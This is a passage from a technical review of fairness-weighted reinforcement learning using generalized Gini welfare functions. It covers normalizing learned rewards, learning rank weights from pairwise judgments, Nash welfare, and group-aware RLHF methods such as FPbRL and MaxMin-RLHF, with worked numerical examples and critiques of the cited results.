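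GGF-A2C was as unequal as A2C. GGF-PPO's much higher score shows that a fairer policy was available, so this was a failure of training and not a property of the GGF. Poor tuning may explain the failure. According to the paper's appendix, Siddique and colleagues tuned the ordinary algorithms with Optuna, an automatic search tool, but took the settings for the GGF versions from the 2020 experiments, which didn't include this problem. Steered A2C's advantage over GGF-A2C is therefore weak evidence that steering can replace fair training.

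With five training runs per method, one unusual run can move an average considerably. Steering raised A2C's total by 95, which is less than the published spreads of 156 for A2C and 116 for the steered version. The gains for PPO and DQN are several times larger than their spreads.

Even these spreads may not describe differences between training runs. In a related maze problem with ten seeds, GGF-A2C's worst-off resource averages 2.79, with a standard deviation of 10.74. If rewards are never negative, ten values with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 8.8, so the spread must come from more than ten values, probably individual test episodes. It therefore doesn't show how often a new training run would give the same result.

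### Where steering worked better

The Four-Room maze has three types of resource. GGF-PPO collected 280 units in total, including 57 of the scarcest resource. Ordinary PPO collected 290 in total but only 0.03 of the scarcest, and steered PPO collected 296 and 0.22. Fair training reduced the total by only 3% relative to ordinary PPO, compared with 31% in Harvest-Regrow, but steering again did little for the worst-off user.

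The species-conservation results are much better. Over 20 seeds, the steered policies had the lowest CVs and the highest densities for the scarcer species, with competitive total reward. Their GGF scores were often similar to the GGF-trained policies' scores and sometimes higher. Steered DQN had a lower CV and a higher GGF score than GGF-DQN. These results appear only as plots, but the baselines are more credible than in Harvest-Regrow because the GGF versions use 2020 settings chosen for this same problem.

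The difference may come from how the two problems are structured. In species conservation, one action can affect both populations at once, and the agent can take any of the five actions without travelling anywhere. QFair can therefore learn how to help the scarcer species from the random actions in its training data. In Harvest-Regrow, the agent must first walk to a neglected crop. If the frozen policy never goes that way, the chance of taking five random steps in a row in the right direction is about one in 100 million.

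An operator can check for this before training a critic by counting how often the worst-off user receives any reward in the recorded data. If that almost never happens, QFair has almost no examples of how to help that user, and a larger $\lambda$ cannot make up for the missing examples. The operator then needs data from a policy that explores more widely, or has to train on the GGF directly.

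## Setting the weights and training a reward aggregator

In the experiments so far, a simulator supplied each user's reward and the researchers picked the rank weights. When the users are people who judge a system's output, training may have to learn up to three things from data:

- a *reward model* for each person or group, which predicts how much they like an outcome;
- the rank weights, which set how much priority the worst-off users get;
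- an *aggregation network*, which replaces the GGF with a more flexible function from the reward vector to one number.

A rater's preference for short answers is evidence about that rater's own reward, but not about how much priority the worst-off rater should have. Setting the rank weights and training the aggregation network therefore require judgments about how rewards should be distributed between people.

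### From comparisons to a policy update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on people's preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

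$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

A single reward model fitted to everybody's choices already aggregates them. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, a policy trained on it optimizes an implicit aggregation rule. A GGF makes the rule explicit, with these steps:

1. Record who made each comparison.
2. Fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons.
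3. Put the groups' rewards on a common scale.
4. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy over many prompts, rank the groups, and give each the weight $g_i$ of its rank.
5. Reward each response $y$ with $\sum_i g_i r_i(y)$, subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and update the policy with PPO.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 as the policy changes.

Each group counts as one user here, whatever its size, so a rater's weight depends on the grouping. If nine raters belong to one group and one rater to another, and the lone rater is worst off, rank weights of (2/3, 1/3) give that rater two-thirds of the weight, compared with 19% if all ten raters were individual users with ordinary Gini weights.

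### Comparisons do not fix a common scale

Adding a constant to all of one user's rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry model fits the data equally well with any constant. The constant is harmless in a plain average because it changes every policy's score by the same amount. A GGF, however, gives the most weight to the worst-off user, and the constant can change who that is. For example, adding 5 to the second user's rewards turns (6, 2, 4) into (6, 7, 4), which makes the third user the worst-off. With rank weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the users' weights change from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). An action with advantages (+1, −1, +0.5) then has a combined advantage of +0.35 instead of −0.15, so training makes it more likely rather than less.

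The unit of reward is also questionable, because a reward difference measures how consistently people choose, which need not match how much they care. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 means that the rater picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a difference of 4.6 means 99%. If 73% of a group prefers one response, the group's reward model also learns a difference of about 1, even if every member has a firm opinion.

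Even a plain average of utilities needs comparable units. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether comparisons contain enough information to secure a high average utility when people's utilities differ. It measures the loss as the ratio of the best possible average utility to the trained policy's average.

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the welfare functions that different assumptions about comparability allow. If neither levels nor differences of utility are comparable between people, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. If only differences are comparable, the sum is allowed, and if only levels are comparable, the minimum and maximum are. A GGF needs both kinds of comparability. The table omits it, but it is allowed when both hold, because shifting everybody's utility by the same amount or multiplying it by the same positive factor never changes how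 the GGF ranks two lists of utilities.

Bradley-Terry rewards are comparable only in their differences, at best, so their levels have to come from another source. In their 2020 work on wildlife and traffic, Siddique and colleagues state that they assume all objectives are equal and deserve the same treatment.

### What each normalization assumes

Suppose the starting language model gives two groups average learned rewards of (1, 6). Policy X gives (4, 7), and policy Y gives (2, 10). Across the starting model's responses, the groups' rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 4. Rewards can range from 0 to 5 for the first group and from 0 to 10 for the second. The table gives the GGF scores with rank weights (2/3, 1/3).

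| Rewards used | Policy X | Policy Y | Assumption about the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | **5.00** | 4.67 | The constants in the reward models are comparable |
| Gain over the starting model | 1.67 | **2.00** | Both groups started equally well off, and their units match |
| Gain divided by standard deviation | **1.17** | 1.00 | Both started equally well off, and typical differences between responses matter equally to both |
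| Rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | **0.73** | 0.60 | The best response is equally good for both, and the worst equally bad |

We can conclude very little from the first row, because adding 5 to the first group's rewards fits the comparisons just as well and makes policy Y win by 8.00 to 7.67.

Measuring gains over the starting model removes the arbitrary constants, including any that differ from prompt to prompt. But it also treats existing disadvantages as zero, so the GGF gives a group no extra weight for being badly served by the starting model. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a group with large reward differences from dominating the gains, but it erases real differences in how much the groups care. Rescaling to a fixed range depends on the two most extreme responses, so one unusual response can change every group's rank.

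Another option is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a group prefers the new response to the starting model's. Win rates range from 0 to 1 and are easy to interpret, but they ignore how much better the preferred response is. Raters could also mark a response they find barely acceptable, which would set a common zero if "barely acceptable" means the same to everyone.

More comparison data cannot decide between these assumptions, but whoever trains the model can score the candidate policies under more than one normalization and check whether the ranking changes, as it does here. Rewards already in a shared unit, such as minutes of waiting, don't need normalization.

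### The case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, object to the GGF for a reason related to scale. They argue that a measure of fairness should satisfy four axioms. Pareto optimality and anonymity correspond to the efficiency and impartiality requirements that a GGF already meets. The other two are:

- *Continuity*: if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as it does.
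- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality*: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each user's returns under them.

They prove that if every state has at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four properties ranks policies by Nash welfare, the product of the users' expected returns. A GGF also satisfies continuity, but not independence.

Their counterexample has two policies with average rewards per step of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375). With rank weights (0.8, 0.2), the first policy scores 0.50 and the second 0.45. Multiplying the second user's rewards by four doesn't change the ratio of that user's rewards under the two policies, but the first policy now scores 0.80 and the second 0.90. The second policy has higher Nash welfare both times, because the factor of four scales the product of the users' rewards equally for both policies.

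For weights of exactly (2/3, 1/3), the appendix claims that a different example reverses the ranking, but it doesn't. The conclusion still holds for these weights. For example, (3, 3) beats (4.5, 2) by 3.00 to 2.83, but multiplying the second user's returns by 2.5 makes it lose by 4.50 to 4.67.

A defender of the GGF can reply that the last axiom rules out comparisons that are sometimes legitimate. If the returns are amounts of money in one currency, multiplying one user's returns by four makes that user richer. That user may no longer be the worst-off, and a fair rule for setting priorities should be able to take this into account. The axiom is more convincing when each user's returns are measured in an arbitrary unit.

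Nash welfare also needs a meaningful zero, which comparison data do not supply, so switching to it solves the problem of arbitrary units but not that of arbitrary constants. The product is 48 for (6, 2, 4) and 60 for (5, 3, 4), so Nash welfare ranks the second list higher. Adding 5 to the second user's returns changes the products to 168 and 160, which reverses the ranking. The GGF ranking with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) reverses too, since the two lists score 3.4 and 3.7 before the change and 5.2 and 5.1 after it. Learned rewards can also be negative, and the product then makes no sense as a measure of welfare, since (−2, −3) has the same product as (2, 3).

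Mandal and Gan prove that the policy that maximizes Nash welfare gives every user at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the policy with the highest minimum across users, where $n$ is the number of users. A GGF lacks this guarantee, because the policy that maximizes it can leave a user with nothing if the others gain enough.

The paper's upper bound on regret is smaller for a GGF than for Nash welfare, mostly because the two scores have different scales. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound on total regret is of order $H^2 S\sqrt{AT}$ for a GGF and $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ for Nash welfare, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound for Nash welfare also grows exponentially with $n$ at any fixed $H$ above 2. But a GGF score is at most $H$, while Nash welfare is a product of $n$ returns and can be as large as $H^n$. Dividing each upper bound by the highest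 possible score leaves $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for the GGF and $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ for Nash welfare.

In this paper, the planning step takes polynomial time for Nash welfare, but its running time for a GGF grows as $n^{O(n)}$ because the method uses one constraint for every ordering of the users. The smaller linear program based on the sums of the $k$ lowest returns would probably avoid this growth, although Mandal and Gan do not try it.

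### Setting the weights by exchange rates

As long as the order of users stays the same, a one-unit gain for the user at rank $k$ can justify a loss of at most $w_k/w_{k+1}$ units for the user at rank $k+1$. A designer can therefore choose the weights by deciding which trades are acceptable.

One parameter is often enough to set the weights. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes welfare functions over ranked utilities in which a single design parameter between 0 and 1 relaxes the strict maximization of the minimum. A natural version for a GGF makes each weight $\alpha$ times the one before, starting from the worst-off user. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the halving weights of earlier experiments. With sixteen users and these weights, a gain of one unit for the worst-off user offsets a loss of up to 32,768 units for the best-off. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit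 is about 4.9 units, and the worst-off user has about 12% of the total weight.

### Learning the weights from judgments

The rank weights have to come from an outside signal, such as people's judgments about which of two distributions is better, because a program cannot learn them by maximizing the GGF score. Gradient ascent on the policy and the weights together would push the weights towards equality and remove the priority for the worst-off. For (6, 2, 4), for example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give 3.4, while equal weights give 4, and no decreasing weights that sum to one give more. Minimizing over the weights instead leads to (1, 0, 0), which counts only the worst-off.

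Once each list is in ascending order, the score is linear in the weights, so fitting them is a logistic regression. For lists $x$ and $y$, let

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \theta_k\,\big(x_{(k)} - y_{(k)}\big), \qquad \theta_1 > \dots > \theta_D > 0.$$

The rank weights are the normalized regression coefficients, $w_k = \theta_k / \sum_j \theta_j$. The sum of the coefficients measures how consistently the judges follow the score. The regression has no intercept because swapping the two lists must swap the probabilities.

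Suppose many judges compare three pairs:

| First list | Second list | Sorted difference | Prefer the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | (3, 4, 5) | (−1, 0, 1) | 18% | −1.5 |
| (2, 4, 9) | (3, 4, 5) | (−1, 0, 4) | 82% | 1.5 |
| (2, 6, 6) | (3, 4, 6) | (−1, 2, 0) | 62% | 0.5 |

The log-odds give three equations. Solving $-\theta_1 + \theta_3 = -1.5$ and $-\theta_1 + 4\theta_3 = 1.5$ gives $\theta_3 = 1$ and $\theta_1 = 2.5$. The third, $-\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 0.5$, then gives $\theta_2 = 1.5$. The coefficients sum to 5, so the rank weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With 200 independent judgments per pair, the standard error of each weight is about 0.01 if the model is correct.

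With more pairs than coefficients, the program maximizes the likelihood numerically. To keep the weights decreasing, it can build them from positive steps:

```
a = softplus(phi)                  # D positive numbers
theta = reverse_cumsum(a)          # positive and decreasing
w = theta / theta.sum()            # rank weights
z = ((sort(x) - sort(y)) * theta).sum()
```

The softplus function, $\log(1+e^{\phi})$, turns any number into a positive one. The reverse cumulative sum adds each entry to all those after it, so the last weight is positive and each earlier weight is larger than the next. When the weights are written in terms of the steps $a_k$, the regression's inputs are the differences between the two lists' sums $L_k$.

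These sums also help in choosing informative questions. In the first pair, none of the second list's sums is smaller, so every GGF ranks that list higher, and a perfectly consistent judge's answer would give no information about the weights. If most judges preferred (2, 4, 6), no GGF would fit their views. In the other two pairs, each list has the larger sum at least once, so the preferred list depends on the weights.

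The lists that judges see must use the same normalized units as the policy's rewards, because weights learned from judgments about income, for instance, may not suit standardized reward-model outputs. The program should also freeze the weights before training the policy, for the reason given above.

Research on decision support has long fitted OWA weights to people's choices. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) infers the weights from the solutions a decision maker picks, and reviews earlier methods based on pairwise comparisons. *RIGA* (2023) elicits preferences interactively. The closest work in machine learning, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), learns from comparisons of utility vectors but covers only weighted power means, in which an exponent $p$ controls the aversion to inequality. In its simulations, the exponent varied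 more when learned from comparisons than from numerical scores. According to the paper, this may be because the loss changes less with $p$ when $p$ is negative, the range where aversion to inequality is strong.

### When a GGF is too rigid

Adding 100 to every entry of both lists leaves the difference between their GGF scores unchanged. A GGF therefore predicts that 62% of the judges would also prefer (102, 106, 106) to (103, 104, 106). People who care more about hardship than about gaps among the well-off would answer differently at the higher level. Asking the same question at a low and a high level is an easy way to test whether a GGF can describe the judges' views.

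If it can't, an aggregation network can fit them better, but an unrestricted network might learn to favour a particular user or even to reward inequality. A safer design takes the smallest of several ranked sums:

$$F(v) = \min_m \Big[c_m + \sum_{k=1}^{D} \theta^{(m)}_k v_{(k)}\Big].$$

Each set of coefficients is positive and decreasing but need not sum to one. The function $F$ is then concave, does not depend on how the users are labeled, and rises with every user's reward and with every transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one. The offsets $c_m$ let the priorities depend on how well off everybody is. In policy training, the slope of $F$ with respect to a user's reward is the coefficient for that user's rank in the smallest sum, so the rest of the training loop stays the same.

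A more flexible aggregator needs more judgments. The trained policy may also reach reward vectors unlike any the judges saw, so its evaluation should include new judgments of the distributions it produces.

### Learning a reward vector through the GGF

*Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) describes FPbRL, a method that combines a GGF with learned rewards. The GGF's rank weights are fixed, and a network learns the reward vector. A judge compares two short segments of behaviour. FPbRL adds up each segment's discounted reward vectors, applies the GGF to each total, and uses the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the judge's choice. It trains the reward network on the prediction errors, then uses PPO to train the policy on the GGF of the expected returns. It alternates between these updates, collecting new comparisons as the policy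 changes.

This differs from fitting one reward model per group, because each comparison is a judgment about everyone's welfare at once. Such data may not reveal the separate rewards. If every segment has one step, outputs of (3.4, 3.4, 3.4) fit the choices exactly as well as (6, 2, 4), since both have the same GGF. A policy trained on the equal outputs would maximize per-step welfare, which penalizes taking turns. Longer segments carry more information about the separate rewards, because the GGF of the summed rewards is not the sum of the per-step GGFs. But they never show which output belongs to which user.

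The judge also scores single segments, while the policy maximizes the GGF of expected returns. Even if training learns the judge's rewards correctly, the policy could therefore still choose the earlier lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10), although the judge would prefer the steady (4, 4) to every one of the lottery's episodes.

The experiments used simulated judges, at least five training runs and three familiar problems: two species, three resources on a grid, and four roads at an intersection. In all three, FPbRL had a higher welfare score and a lower coefficient of variation over 100 test episodes than ordinary PPO and preference-based training on a single reward. Total waiting time at the intersection was slightly higher with FPbRL. Siddique and colleagues publish the results only as charts. Their weights start at 1 and halve at each step without being normalized to sum to 1, so their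 welfare scores are 1.5 times those of a normalized GGF for two users and 1.875 times for four.

Neither baseline optimizes a GGF, so the results show the benefit of the fairness objective more clearly than the quality of the learned rewards. Comparing FPbRL with GGF-PPO trained on the true rewards would show how much welfare is lost by learning rewards from comparisons. The journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), adds simulated judges that are short-sighted or make errors, and reports that FPbRL still balances efficiency and equity. Neither version reports a test with human judges.

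### Language models trained for the worst-off group

The best-documented language-model experiment, in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), uses the limiting weights (1, 0), which count only the worst-off group. The paper first shows that a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by group size. The paper's lower bound on the resulting loss to a group rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks.

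They measured this with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the single reward model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin flip would.

MaxMin-RLHF instead learns several reward models without knowing which group each rater belongs to. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats. In the experiments, all raters were in the right group after the fourth round. The method then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes a PPO step to raise that group's reward.

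A small test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Of the simulated preference data, 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones.

The larger test used the seven-billion-parameter language model Tulu2-7B on three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, using 50 prompts. The table averages the published win rates over the three pairs. The ratios describe single reward models trained on preferences from a mix of raters.

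| Training | First group (majority) | Second group (minority) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single model, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single model, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single model, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single model, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

On these averages, MaxMin-RLHF helped the second group without hurting the first. But with only 50 prompts, a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the gains are less certain than the decimals make them look. MaxMin-RLHF also seems, from the description of the data, to have learned from equal numbers of raters from each group. If so, it should be compared with the 1:1 model, which reduces the second group's gain from 12 points to about 4.

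The experiment also makes two changes at once, giving each group its own reward model and optimizing the minimum. Training on the plain average of the two reward models would separate these effects. Repeating the test with weights such as (2/3, 1/3) would then show whether a GGF does better than both the average and the minimum. This test would need to normalize the rewards first, because Chakraborty and colleagues' published algorithm compares the groups' learned rewards directly. An arbitrary constant in one reward model could therefore make the same group look worst off throughout training.

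### Recent work with groups of raters

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares four rules for combining groups' rewards: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule. In its *federated* setting, each group sends its rewards to a central server, which applies the rule to each question separately. Under the minimum, a group's good result on one question therefore cannot make up for a bad one on another.

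The adaptive rule uses the plain average while a fairness index is at least 0.9. Below that, it scores a question by

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\alpha_i r_i}\Big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is larger for groups with poor past results. A difference of 0.1 in past alignment scores makes one group's $\alpha_i$ about 2.7 times another's, so the weights depend on the size of the gap and not only on the ranking. Within a single question, the formula favours inequality. If two groups have equal histories and so $\alpha_i = 0.5$ each, rewards of (0, 1) score 0.28 and (0.5, 0.5) score 0.25. Any priority for the worse-off group therefore comes from its history.

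*APPA* (2026) also adapts group weights to past rewards and uses a fairness threshold. Across two datasets, two tasks and three families of language models, it improved the worst group's result by up to 28% over plain averaging. In most cases, it also achieved higher overall alignment than using the minimum. This is some evidence that a rule between the average and the minimum can be useful, but the tests covered only multiple-choice questions. The results also cannot be credited to a GGF, because APPA's weights do not follow a fixed ranking.

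No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a large language model on a GGF with strictly decreasing rank weights. *Projection Optimization* (2025) reports that most earlier work combines rewards or models by weighted sums, some optimizes the worst-off group, and only one paper uses a nonlinear aggregate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes calibrated weighted sums as the common way to combine several rewards for a language model. *LEMUR* uses a GGF only to evaluate its policies.
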